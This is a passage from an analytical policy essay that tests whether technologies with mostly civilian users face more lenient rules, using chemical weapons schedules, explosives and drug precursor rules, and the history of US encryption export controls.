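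Vaynman and Volpe start biotechnology's period of wide civilian use in 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. But they also say that civilian uses multiplied only after 1973, when techniques for modifying living organisms became available. If that period began in 1973 instead, states would have banned biological weapons through the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention while civilian biotechnology was still small, and failed to add inspections after it had grown. That sequence fits both the theory and the weak form of the claim better than the published coding does.

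The order of events for drones is a problem for the claim. The second period begins in 2006 because the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence that year, which helped to create the civilian market. On this account, a more lenient rule came before most of the civilian users.

Export controls on drones weakened as the civilian market grew. In 1987 the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their missile exports, agreed to restrict drones with a range of 300 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms. By 2012 those restrictions covered only 7% of drone systems. But in 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules for some of its advanced drones, which are not the kind that photographers and farmers buy.

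### What the dataset leaves out

Treaties between states are a poor guide to domestic rules. Many countries strictly limit how civilians may use, transport and store explosives, yet the international ban on anti-personnel mines relies mostly on self-reporting by governments. No arms-control treaty covers semiconductors, but the United States restricts their export. So a technology in the dead zone may still face strict rules if one government can impose them without others' consent.

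Integration also differs from civilian share because it mostly measures how many kinds of use a technology has, rather than how its total use divides between soldiers and civilians. Modern rifles get a low civilian grade because civilians use them only for sport and personal defence, no matter how many people own one. Drones since 2006 get a high grade for both military and civilian use, which would fit a civilian share of either 20% or 90%.

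Vaynman and Volpe coded the technologies themselves. They published their codebook and reasons, so readers can check their judgements, but a coder who knows how the negotiations ended may find it hard to keep that knowledge from influencing the grades. Borderline decisions are important because every technology must be graded either high or low. They are fairly candid about weak cases, treating at least five episodes as neutral. These include early rifles, which had too little military value for states to bother limiting, and airships, on which the victors of a war imposed limits.

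They also left out everything that can't be a weapon or carry one. That excluded components, technologies that only improve weapons, support functions such as communication and cryptology, and the means of production. Encryption is therefore missing from the dataset, while gene synthesis and satellite imagery appear only as small parts of biotechnology and space.

In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe quickly grade twelve of the technologies they excluded. All twelve have high integration, and ten of them, including semiconductors, electricity, railways and high-performance computers, have low distinguishability. Adding them would have put many more technologies without treaties in the dead zone, which would have seemed to support the theory. Vaynman and Volpe left them out because states had little reason to limit these technologies, so the lack of treaties is not evidence of an obstacle.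 This is a good reason to exclude them from a study of arms control, but it leaves the study with little evidence about ordinary commercial technologies, for which the claim about civilian use matters most.

Vaynman and Volpe end the study by predicting that AI will fall in the dead zone. They expect armed forces and businesses to use it widely, and telling a military system from a civilian one may require access to its inner workings. They suggest that states try to regulate how others use AI instead of what they possess, although a government could then respond only after the damage was done. But they describe AI as an enabling technology, and they excluded enabling technologies from their dataset, so their prediction extrapolates from weapons to something that is mostly not a weapon.

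### Who receives dual-use exports

Export licences are closer than treaties to the rules that most companies deal with. Fuhrmann (2008), in *Exporting Mass Destruction?*, analysed licensed American dual-use exports to 128 countries between 1991 and 2001. He defines dual-use goods as those that could serve either a legitimate civilian purpose or a programme to build weapons of mass destruction. He reasons that governments want the gains from this trade but fear arming an enemy, so he expects them to promote exports to countries where they have security guarantees and restrict exports to countries that pose a threat.

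He tested eight hypotheses, drawing on earlier research into how conflict, alliances and democracy affect trade. Democracy had a positive and statistically significant effect on a country's dual-use imports from the United States. Having or seeking weapons of mass destruction did not necessarily reduce those imports. The results varied slightly with how he measured exports.

The finding on democracy suggests that the buying country's politics affect how strictly officials treat a product, which shouldn't matter much if the mix of the product's users determined their decisions. The finding on weapons programmes fits poorly with a different explanation, that strictness depends on the worst harm a product could do, because one would then expect officials to be strictest with a country trying to build a bomb.

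However, exports depend on demand as well as on official permission. Democracies may have received more because their companies ordered more, and a government with a weapons programme may have kept applying for goods in the hope that some would be approved. Data on licensed exports also omit products that need no licence, so they can't show why those products are exempt. Fuhrmann's results are better evidence about which buyers get controlled goods than about which goods governments control.

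Alekseev's more recent *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* finds that both the regulation of dual-use goods and the trade in them respond to changes in the security environment. A new rivalry between two countries can change that environment even if the goods' users stay the same. The paper also models what governments ought to do. In the simple two-country version, the best export tax depends on a trade-off between a good's "military centrality", roughly its importance to armed forces, and its "distortion centrality", roughly the economic distortions connected with it. This is consistent with the weak form of the claim, since a good that matters little to any army should, other things equal, face a lower tax.

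### Smaller collections of cases

Other researchers have compared a few technologies in more depth, but they chose their cases for other purposes. Harris's collection on nuclear, biological and information technology came out of an American Academy of Arts and Sciences project. Its contributors asked which rules governments had adopted, what had obstructed those rules and how each technology's characteristics affected the prospects for control. Their guiding questions did not include the balance between civilian and military users. All three technologies also raised fears of massive harm, so the collection has no low-risk technology for comparison.

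*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for international agreements on AI from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the treaties that cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. It describes the purpose, powers and governance of each, along with a case of suspected or proven non-compliance, but not the civilian share of the technology. Because it covers only arrangements that states managed to create, it can't explain why other technologies have none. The paper also reports that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information, which supports the argument about disclosure.

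*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways, and also because they differ from one another. He compares them on whether they pose security or safety risks, whether they are dual use, how hard it is for newcomers to compete, and whether there are physical assets to control. He mentions that they also differ in whether their uses are mainly public or private, which is close to civilian share, but leaves this out of his comparison table.

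That table marks dual use only as yes or no. Nuclear technology, the internet and encryption are all marked yes, although international inspectors check nuclear plants and private organisations set the internet's technical standards, so the label can't explain the difference. Only the internet is marked no for security or safety risks, which might explain why governments left so much of it to private bodies. But its developers also built it mainly for non-military use, so the lack of marked risks and the civilian use would again both predict lenient regulation.

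Vermeer considers recombinant DNA research and the editing of human embryos separately from biological weapons, and so classifies genetic engineering as not dual use. Harris treats biotechnology as a leading example of dual use, as do Vaynman and Volpe. Anyone pooling these collections into a larger test would have to settle that disagreement before measuring civilian share.

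## Chemical precursors: rules that count commercial use

Most precursors of poison gas, explosives and illegal drugs are also ordinary industrial chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention still lists commercial production among the factors that determine how closely a chemical is monitored, although the Wassenaar criteria give civilian use almost no weight and the United States has dropped its predominance test.

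### Banned purposes and listed chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon mainly by its intended use. The OPCW's text counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, and exempts them only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A textile mill can therefore hold ten tonnes of a chemical for dyeing, but the same ten tonnes is a chemical weapon if a firm holds it to make mustard gas, even before it makes any.

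A large civilian market does not exempt a chemical from this test. Water companies and plastics makers use huge amounts of chlorine, and it is on none of the convention's lists, although Vaynman and Volpe mistakenly give it as an example of a listed chemical. Releasing it to choke people still counts as using a chemical weapon, and OPCW investigators concluded that attackers had done this in Syria.

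Inspectors can't inspect an intention, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, that direct them to particular chemicals. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* makes clear that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. It also sets out guidelines for deciding which schedule a chemical belongs on, and these combine risk with commerce:

- Schedule 1 is for chemicals that somebody has developed or used as weapons, or that otherwise pose a high risk, and that have "little or no use" for permitted purposes.
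- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and are "not produced in large commercial quantities" for permitted purposes.
- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that somebody has used as weapons, or that otherwise pose a risk, and that "may be produced in large commercial quantities".

The guidelines require governments to take all the criteria into account, but don't rank them or define "large". UK government guidance (2016) fairly describes the resulting lists as "roughly based on the degree of commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare".

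Phosgene's placement on Schedule 3, alongside hydrogen cyanide, suggests that commercial use influences scheduling. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and that history alone would qualify it for Schedule 1. But manufacturers use it to make polyurethanes, polycarbonate resins, medicines and insecticides, according to the OPCW's *Most traded scheduled chemicals 2022* (2022). Its placement may also reflect its reduced military value, since a modern army would probably prefer a nerve agent.

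### What each schedule requires

The treaty's detailed rules, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, allow a country to hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. The country must make most of its supply at a single small facility, in vessels of no more than 100 litres. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare that production.

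The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are very strict, but they inconvenience hardly anybody because no ordinary industry needs nerve agents. Governments have made exceptions for the few lawful users. For example, saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is on Schedule 1, but shipments of five milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic use are exempt from the usual 30 days' notice.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Unlisted organic chemicals |
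|---|---|---|---|---|
| National limit | 1 tonne | None | None | None |
| A site must declare above | Any amount, except in small laboratories | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |
| Inspectors may visit above | Any declared amount | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
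| Transfers to member states | Permitted purposes only, with advance notice | Allowed and reported | Allowed and reported | No specific rule |
| Transfers to non-members | Banned | Banned | Allowed with an end-use certificate | No specific rule |

The last column fits the claim poorly. It covers plants that make unscheduled chemicals, so their lawful share of use is as high as any in the industry. They still have to declare themselves and admit inspectors, because the same equipment could make more dangerous chemicals. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of these rules, the only blanket exemption is for sites that make nothing but explosives or hydrocarbons.

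### Two mustard precursors

Thiodiglycol and triethanolamine are as close to a controlled comparison as the schedules offer. *Toxicity assessment of thiodiglycol* (2005) describes thiodiglycol as a precursor of sulfur mustard, and the Stimson Center, an American research organisation, describes triethanolamine as a precursor of the nitrogen mustard HN3. Both mustards blister the skin and are on Schedule 1, but thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2 and triethanolamine on Schedule 3.

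Both precursors have many lawful uses, but the scale of use differs. The OPCW lists inks, dyes, lubricants, plastics, cosmetics and arthritis drugs for thiodiglycol, and detergents, toiletries, cement, car wax and hand cleaners for triethanolamine. S&P Global (2024) put world demand for ethanolamines, the family that includes triethanolamine, at about 2.0 million tonnes in 2023. Australia's former chemicals regulator, NICNAS, recorded between 1,000 and 9,999 tonnes of triethanolamine itself on its 2006 list of high-volume chemicals. The evidence for thiodiglycol is weaker, because the toxicity assessment's phrase "low to moderate commercial use" describes Schedule 2 chemicals in general and isn't a measurement.

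The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the Schedule 2 rules and the Schedule 3 part of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* show how much depends on the difference:

| Duty | Thiodiglycol | Triethanolamine |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Sites that produce, process or consume more than 1 tonne a year | Sites that produce more than 30 tonnes a year |
| How they report amounts | Totals | Broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes |
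| Inspection threshold | 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Minimum notice of an inspection | 48 hours | 120 hours |
| Normal maximum length | 96 hours | 24 hours |
| Access to company records | Required, as appropriate | Only if the inspected state agrees |
| Sampling | Required | Optional |
| Sale to a non-member state | Banned | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

A factory that buys 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to blend into ink has to declare it and may be inspected. If the factory also buys 50 tonnes of triethanolamine a year to blend into floor polish, it does not have to declare that chemical, because Schedule 3 site declarations cover only producers. If it started making the triethanolamine itself, it would have to declare it, but 50 tonnes a year would still be well below the inspection threshold.

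The export rule affects few buyers, since only North Korea, Egypt, Israel and South Sudan were outside the convention when Vaynman and Volpe compiled their data. But an Egyptian manufacturer, for example, can't lawfully import thiodiglycol from any member state, though it can import triethanolamine if the Egyptian government certifies its use.

Because member states have given up chemical weapons, the civilian share of both precursors is probably close to 100%. They differ in the number of tonnes produced, so the more lenient rules for one are hard to attribute to a higher civilian share. A defender of the claim could answer that the same diversion is a smaller fraction of a larger market. If criminals diverted one tonne, the lawful share would be 99.99% in a market of 10,000 tonnes and 99.9999% in a market of a million tonnes. That answer preserves the weak form of the claim, and in the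 illustrative model the smaller harmful share would make a given rule less worthwhile. But the treaty's guidelines refer to the quantity that industry produces, not to the fraction that criminals divert.

A government worried only about diversion could reasonably want more inspections of a larger industry, because missing material can be harder to notice at larger plants. Ten missing tonnes would be conspicuous at a plant that makes 100 tonnes of a chemical, but might look like a measuring error at one that makes 100,000. Yet Schedule 3 provides for fewer inspections of the larger industry, which suggests that the negotiators were trying to limit the burden on commerce.

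The comparison is imperfect because the agents made from the two precursors have different military histories. Armies used sulfur mustard in the First World War, and Iraq used it again in the 1980s, whereas nitrogen mustards have almost no battlefield history. The negotiators may have put thiodiglycol on the stricter schedule partly for that reason. These similar precursors differ in commercial scale and carry very different duties, but we can't tell from this pair how much of the difference in duties is due to commercial scale.

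Some of the rules are the same for thiodiglycol and triethanolamine. In Belgium's Walloon region, guidance from the regional economic administration, SPW Économie, gives a 30% cut-off both for mixtures containing Schedule 2 precursors such as thiodiglycol (*Schedule 2 products*) and for trade in mixtures containing Schedule 3 chemicals such as triethanolamine (*Schedule 3 products*). A hand cleaner with a little triethanolamine or a dye with a little thiodiglycol therefore stays outside the reporting system.

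National laws also distinguish less between the schedules than the treaty does. The OPCW (2025) counted 118 member states that had put Schedule 2 production reporting fully into their own law by 31 July 2025, and 119 that had done so for Schedule 3. Both are about 60% of the membership. States that legislate seem to adopt both requirements, even though Schedule 3 covers a bigger industry. Even where the reporting works, the quantities that buyers and sellers declare for the same trade don't always match. According to an overview published by the WTO, this was partly why OPCW member states adopted common definitions of "import" and "export" in 2008.

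### What the chemical industry negotiated

Governments began negotiating a complete ban on chemical weapons in 1980. According to Vaynman and Volpe, Western governments would not agree to a treaty without mandatory on-site inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted such inspections in 1987. The negotiators then had to decide how to check thousands of civilian plants without exposing their trade secrets or unrelated military work.

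Many governments already inspected chemical plants, so the industry had more experience than the diplomats in protecting confidential information during inspections. Companies helped the negotiators write procedures for doing so.

Other parts of the final text also suit chemical companies, whoever first proposed them. A triethanolamine producer can report its output in a range so wide that a competitor would learn little from it. Inspections of plants that make unlisted chemicals began only in the fourth year of the treaty. The yearly limit on inspections of a country's Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites combined is three plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower.

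That formula favours large industries. A country with 40 such sites can receive at most five inspections a year, or one for every eight sites. A country with 1,000 sites reaches the ceiling of 20, or one for every fifty. The ceiling applies from 340 sites upwards, and beyond that every new site lowers the odds of an inspection for all the others. Thiodiglycol plants are outside this limit, but no single plant can receive more than two routine inspections a year.

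Lobbying explains the treaty's details better than it explains why the treaty exists. The industry was large, organised and involved early, but it still accepted international inspectors. It influenced how often they visit, how long they stay and what they can look at.

### Export licences for ordinary chemicals

The Australia Group, an informal group of governments founded in 1985, coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Its members agree on common lists and apply them through their own licensing laws. Vaynman and Volpe note that it has no formal verification system.

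Thiodiglycol and triethanolamine are both on the group's list of chemical weapons precursors, and an exporter in a member country generally needs permission to ship either. The large difference between their commercial markets, which matters a great deal under the convention, has little effect on these export controls. The list also includes some chemicals that are on none of the convention's schedules, such as sodium fluoride, an ingredient of toothpaste, and sodium cyanide, which gold mines use in bulk.

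The European Union's control list, which incorporates the group's precursors, relieves ordinary commerce differently, by exempting consumer goods in retail packaging. A supermarket can export toothpaste without a licence, but a chemical company needs one to export the sodium fluoride used to make it. This is much more precise than exempting any chemical whose users are mostly harmless, and it works because nobody could cheaply collect a useful quantity from thousands of tubes.

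### Explosives: which civilians?

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, covers chemicals that people can use to make homemade bombs. It divides them into restricted and reportable substances. Members of the public may not buy, possess or use a restricted substance above a set concentration unless their country has a licensing system that allows it. Sellers must check that a business customer's trade plausibly requires the product, and keep records for 18 months. The public can freely buy reportable substances, such as acetone, but sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

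Sulphuric acid shows that a chemical's ordinary uses may do little to protect it from restriction. Under the 2013 regulation, it was only reportable. The 2019 replacement restricted it above 15%, although a country may license members of the public to use it at up to 40%. Nothing suggests that the acid had become less useful to lawful buyers in the meantime. According to the new regulation's preamble, the old rules had reduced the threat, but controls needed to be stronger. The new regulation also gave the European Commission until February 2026 to evaluate the system.

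Hobbyists and farmers are both civilians, but under this regulation a hobbyist may face a ban, while a farmer or a cleaning company can keep buying after a check. Because businesses probably buy most of the volume, the rule can exclude many households without stopping much of the trade. Predictions based on the number of civilian users would therefore differ from those based on the volume civilians buy, and the regulation fits the volume-based prediction better.

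Attackers can exploit the professional exemption by posing as professionals. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, had set up a farm business and used it to buy fertiliser for his bomb. Checking a customer's occupation is easy for everyone, but it is least reliable against the kind of careful attacker who causes the most harm.

### The lapse of American facility security

The United States had a different kind of rule, for sites that stored dangerous chemicals. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which Congress authorised in 2006, a site that held more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. If officials considered the site high-risk, it also needed an approved security plan. About 3,200 sites were classed as high-risk when the programme ended.

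This programme made a similar distinction between the two mustard precursors. According to the chemicals database of NOAA, the American oceans and weather agency, the threshold was 2.2 pounds at a concentration of 30% for thiodiglycol and 220 pounds at 80% for triethanolamine. Both thresholds were far below the convention's, because a thief needs much less than an army does, but the chemical with the larger market again had the more lenient one.

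On 28 July 2023 the programme's legal authority expired. The House of Representatives had just voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension by unanimous consent. Two years later Congress still had not restored the authority. The department could offer voluntary advice, but could no longer require a site to report its chemicals or carry out a security plan.

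A temporary law and one determined senator are enough to explain this sharp loosening, though none of the general theories would have predicted its date. It had nothing to do with a change in who used the chemicals. Industry lobbying doesn't explain it, because the main chemical trade associations wanted the programme renewed. Companies that had already paid for fences, cameras and staff checks had little to gain from its disappearance.

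### Drugs: a large lawful market and a strict rule

The 1988 United Nations drug trafficking convention also requires the International Narcotics Control Board to consider "the extent, importance and diversity of the licit use of the substance" before recommending control of a precursor. The Board must also consider whether lawful users and traffickers could switch to other substances. These questions are similar to those in the illustrative model because they concern a rule's burden and its likely effect.

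The convention has two tables of precursors. Governments must monitor trade in both, and a country can ask for notice before any shipment of a Table I chemical arrives. Common solvents such as acetone and toluene are in Table II, as the weak form of the claim would predict. But in 2001 governments moved acetic anhydride from Table II to Table I because of its importance to heroin producers, even though industry still used it on a large scale to make cellulose acetate, the material in cigarette filters.

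National rules can be much stricter. Millions of people take the decongestant pseudoephedrine for colds, but some use it to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, American federal law has limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, and shops must keep the product out of reach, check identification and record the sale. Buyers are overwhelmingly lawful, so the quantity cap is the clearest counterexample to the strong form among the precursor rules.

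Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the effects of an earlier crackdown, in 1995, when American authorities shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions nearly did within eighteen. The intervention was unusually effective because so much of the supply came from two sources, but traffickers found others. Officials who rely on precursor control may have to keep extending it to new sellers and substances, which adds to the burden on lawful users each time.

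### Exemption or graded control?

These regimes score from 0 to 4 on the leniency scale, where a higher score means a stricter rule, even though all of the chemicals except those in Schedule 1 have overwhelmingly lawful uses.

| Regime | Use and sale at home | Export |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Schedule 2 | 2 | 2 to members, 4 to non-members |
| Schedule 3 | 2 for large producers, 0 for users | 2 to members, 3 to non-members |
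| Unlisted organic chemicals | 2 for large producers | 0 |
| Australia Group precursors | Not covered | 3 |
| EU explosives precursors, restricted | 4 for the public, 3 for businesses | Not covered |
| EU explosives precursors, reportable | 2 | Not covered |
| US facility security programme | 2, or 3 for high-risk sites; 1 after July 2023 | Not covered |
| 1988 drug convention | 2 | 2 |
| US retail sales of pseudoephedrine | 4 | Not covered |

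The scale understates the difference between Schedules 2 and 3. Producers of chemicals on either schedule score 2 at home, but a Schedule 2 producer may face inspectors at 10 tonnes and a Schedule 3 producer only at 200. Under the convention, a large commercial market mainly raises thresholds and shortens inspections, which the scale doesn't measure because it is based on types of rule.

Full exemptions are narrow. They cover retail packages, weak mixtures and firms that use triethanolamine without making it, and chlorine does not have to be declared under the convention at all. For most precursors, a large civilian market led to lighter controls. This is unusually direct support for the weak form of the claim, because two treaties list lawful use among their criteria. The strong form fails because governments imposed caps or licences on several everyday chemicals once they were worried enough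 about bombs, poison gas or drugs.

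## Strong encryption: one technology before and after mass civilian use

Encryption can show what governments do when a large civilian market appears, unlike most chemical precursors, which had such markets before anybody wrote rules about them. In 1970 hardly anyone outside government used strong encryption, and now almost everyone with a phone does, usually without noticing. American export rules for it changed many times in between.

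The key to an encrypted message is a long number. Someone without the key can try every possible number, but each extra bit doubles how many there are. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a student at MIT found a 40-bit key in eight days on an $83,000 computer, which could have tested every possible key in 15 days. The same machine would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key. A government that wants its firms to sell encryption abroad, but also wants to read foreigners' messages, will therefore care a lot about key length.

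### Munitions with civilian buyers

Until the 1970s the most advanced encryption techniques were classified, and almost nobody except soldiers, diplomats and spies used them. In 1977 the American government issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher based on an IBM design, for its own unclassified data and recommended it to businesses. Banks came to rely on it. By 1986 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had certified more than 400 products that used DES, according to the National Research Council.

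Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but exports were restricted because encryption was on the Munitions List. Until 1983, every sale abroad needed its own licence from the State Department. The list was for items that were "inherently military in character", whatever the buyer meant to do with them, so a cipher machine for a bank was legally a munition. Yet the major military powers mostly built their own ciphers, and most foreign customers for American commercial products were probably civilians. If so, encryption was a counterexample to the strong form of the claim for nearly twenty years.

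The State Department loosened its rules in small steps. From 1983, one licence could cover many buyers. By 1990 the department had given up control of products that only confirm a user's identity or detect tampering, since these don't hide a message's contents. In 1992 it agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market software with 40-bit keys could move to the Commerce Department's control. Commerce usually reviewed a product once and then let the firm sell it without asking again. The National Research Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise.

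Banks got much better terms, since a product of any strength could leave the Munitions List if it was only for banking or money transactions. National security officials accepted that the world's financial system deserved strong protection. They freed this one use, which they valued and could recognise, but kept control of the technology. Financial firms were the main customers for encryption at the time, so the exemption looks like good evidence that dominant civilian use predicts leniency. But if the mix of customers had been the reason, officials could have freed DES for everybody, since most of its buyers were respectable banks.

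### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES. It was the first such device a major company had marketed, and the government worried that a mass market for encrypted phones would make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls with a classified cipher. But the government would arrange for copies of the keys to be kept in escrow, where investigators with legal authority could get them.

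Nearly all the written comments on the proposal were hostile, but the government adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary standard, and AT&T put the chip in its phone. One of the first effects of a possible mass civilian market was therefore an attempt to prevent it, and the National Research Council is fairly explicit that this was part of the purpose.

Officials then offered easier exports in exchange for key escrow. In 1995 they proposed moving software with keys of up to 64 bits to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction if its makers arranged for a trusted party to hold a spare key. Foreign customers might reasonably have preferred products without a spare key that American authorities could use.

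### Freer exports, 1996 to 2000

In 1996 a National Research Council committee, thirteen of whose sixteen members had clearance to see classified evidence, recommended that export controls on encryption be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". It thought widespread civilian use was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It also thought encryption was more dual-use than most items on the Munitions List, but was unwilling to remove it entirely, because encryption is critical to armed forces and has few substitutes. Keeping some controls would "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adjust. In the meantime, the committee advised making 56-bit DES easy to export.

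The Clinton administration moved all commercial encryption to the Commerce Department later that year but kept many of the old conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) explains that a firm could export 56-bit products only if it promised to develop a key-recovery system within two years. Products that already had such a system could be exported with keys of any length. The Justice Department gained a vote on export policy, which suggests that police access mattered as much as spying.

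In 1998 the administration dropped the promise and let firms export 56-bit products after a single review. It also extended the banks' favourable treatment to insurers, health companies and, with some limits, online merchants. In September 1999 it went much further. Under the regulations of January 2000, firms could sell encryption of any strength to private buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. They still had to report many of their sales.

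Nobody counted the users of encryption in these years, so the best one can do is to set the rules beside rougher signs of civilian use:

| Date | American export rule | Signs of civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1977 | A licence for each sale | A small commercial market |
| 1983 | One licence can cover many buyers | Banks adopting DES; over 400 certified products by 1986 |
| Early 1990s | Any strength for banking; 40 bits for mass-market software | Financial firms the main customers |
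| 1996 | Commerce Department takes over; 56 bits with a promise of key recovery | "Not used widely" at home or abroad |
| 1998 | 56 bits after one review; any strength for more industries | Online shopping growing |
| 2000 | Any strength for most private buyers after one review | About half of American adults online |

The two columns move together, as the weak form of the claim predicts, but the 1996 entry makes it harder to tell which caused which. The National Research Council wrote that cryptography "is not used widely either in the United States or abroad", and suspected that export controls were partly to blame, along with a general lack of interest in security. Software companies preferred to sell one product everywhere, so many gave Americans the weakened export version too. Because strict rules had kept civilian use down, some of the later growth must have been a result of leniency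 rather than its cause.

### The Wassenaar exemption for retail products

Other exporting countries were loosening some controls while tightening others. The Wassenaar Arrangement's General Software Note had exempted mass-market software from control, including encryption software. In December 1998 the members replaced it, for encryption, with a Cryptography Note that required them to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. This tightened controls on software, which suited American firms that had complained about less restricted competitors. At the same meeting the members moved encryption off the stricter Sensitive List, and two years later they dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products.

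The note comes closer to the claim than anything in Wassenaar's general criteria, but its test is based on how people buy a product rather than who uses it. A product qualifies if shops sell it from stock to anyone, customers can install it without much help, and they can't easily alter the cipher. Nearly all buyers of such a product will be civilians, but a specialised program for hospitals might have equally civilian buyers and still fail the test because shops don't stock it for the general public.

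This makes sense if the worry is enforcement. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, said of computers sold in retail mass markets that "it will be impractical to control them". The National Research Council thought the same was true of products with encryption. Its committee considered the controls reasonably effective for hardware but much less so for software, which anyone could copy across a border.

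### What made the United States give way?

Civilian use was growing in the 1990s, but so were foreign competition, litigation and lobbying, and the Cold War had just ended. The order of events partly separates their effects on regulation.

The best numbers are on the availability of encryption products outside the United States. From 1993 the firm Trusted Information Systems counted encryption products worldwide and presented the results to Congress. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the count and reported 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. Britain had the most products, with 139, and Germany had 104. The update appeared in June 1999, three months before the administration announced its largest concession.

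These are counts of products, not sales. The researchers searched the web and asked on mailing lists, so some of the 149 additions may have been older products that nobody had noticed. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned for looser rules, paid for part of the work. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, had found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign maker. The two findings are compatible, because a specialised foreign security program is a poor substitute for a word processor or browser with built-in encryption.

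That gap gave the United States a chokepoint for a while. American firms made over half of the world's sales in information technology, and foreign rivals hadn't yet filled the market that the controls left open, though some later did. Hoffman and colleagues quote what a presidential advisory subcommittee reported in 1998 about Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within four years, Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking.

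Foreign availability probably mattered, but it can't have been enough on its own, because Congress had heard about hundreds of foreign products by the mid-1990s and the administration still kept its controls. When the administration moved encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, it set aside the legal provisions that would have required officials to consider foreign availability. It is unlikely to have done this if it had already decided to yield to foreign competition.

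### Bernstein, Junger and the right to publish code

The courts are a popular explanation. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, the version people can read. Officials treated putting code on the internet as an export. A federal court in California held that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the export licensing system was a prior restraint, or censorship before publication. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and that rejected applicants couldn't go to a judge.

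The administration announced the liberalisation four months later. The timing is weak evidence that it feared losing, because the ruling was not secure. The appeals court withdrew the ruling at the end of September to hear the case again, then sent the case back to the original panel after the new rules came out. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code.

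Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, lost a similar case in 1998. An appeals court revived it in April 2000, too late to have influenced the January rules. In a third case, Philip Karn challenged a decision that let him export a book of source code but not a diskette of the same code, and the court dismissed his claims. According to the Congressional Research Service, the results generally depended on whether judges saw code mainly as expression or as a working device.

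The dissenting judge in Bernstein's case argued that the "overwhelming majority" of people use source code to protect their messages, not to express ideas. The judge treated this as a reason to uphold the controls, so counting lawful civilian uses weakened the case for leniency.

Litigation may well explain why the final rules were more lenient on source code than the September proposal had been, but it doesn't explain the relaxations of 1996 and 1998, most of which concerned finished products that no court had forced the government to release.

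### Lobbying, the Cold War and broken ciphers

Industry had been asking for change throughout, and by 1999 most of the House of Representatives supported it. Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act in February with 204 co-sponsors, a number that later reached 258 of the 435 members. The bill would have ended licensing for a wide range of products after a 15-day review and barred the government from demanding key escrow. The administration opposed it, and two House committees rewrote it to permit strict controls. The bill never passed, and after September 1999 it would have changed much less, because the administration had by then conceded much of what the companies wanted.

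The end of the Cold War does not explain the timing well. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and CoCom, the Western export-control group aimed at the communist bloc, dissolved in 1994, but strong commercial encryption stayed on the U.S. Munitions List until the end of 1996. American intelligence agencies also wanted to read the messages of many other governments, and the FBI was worried about criminals at home.

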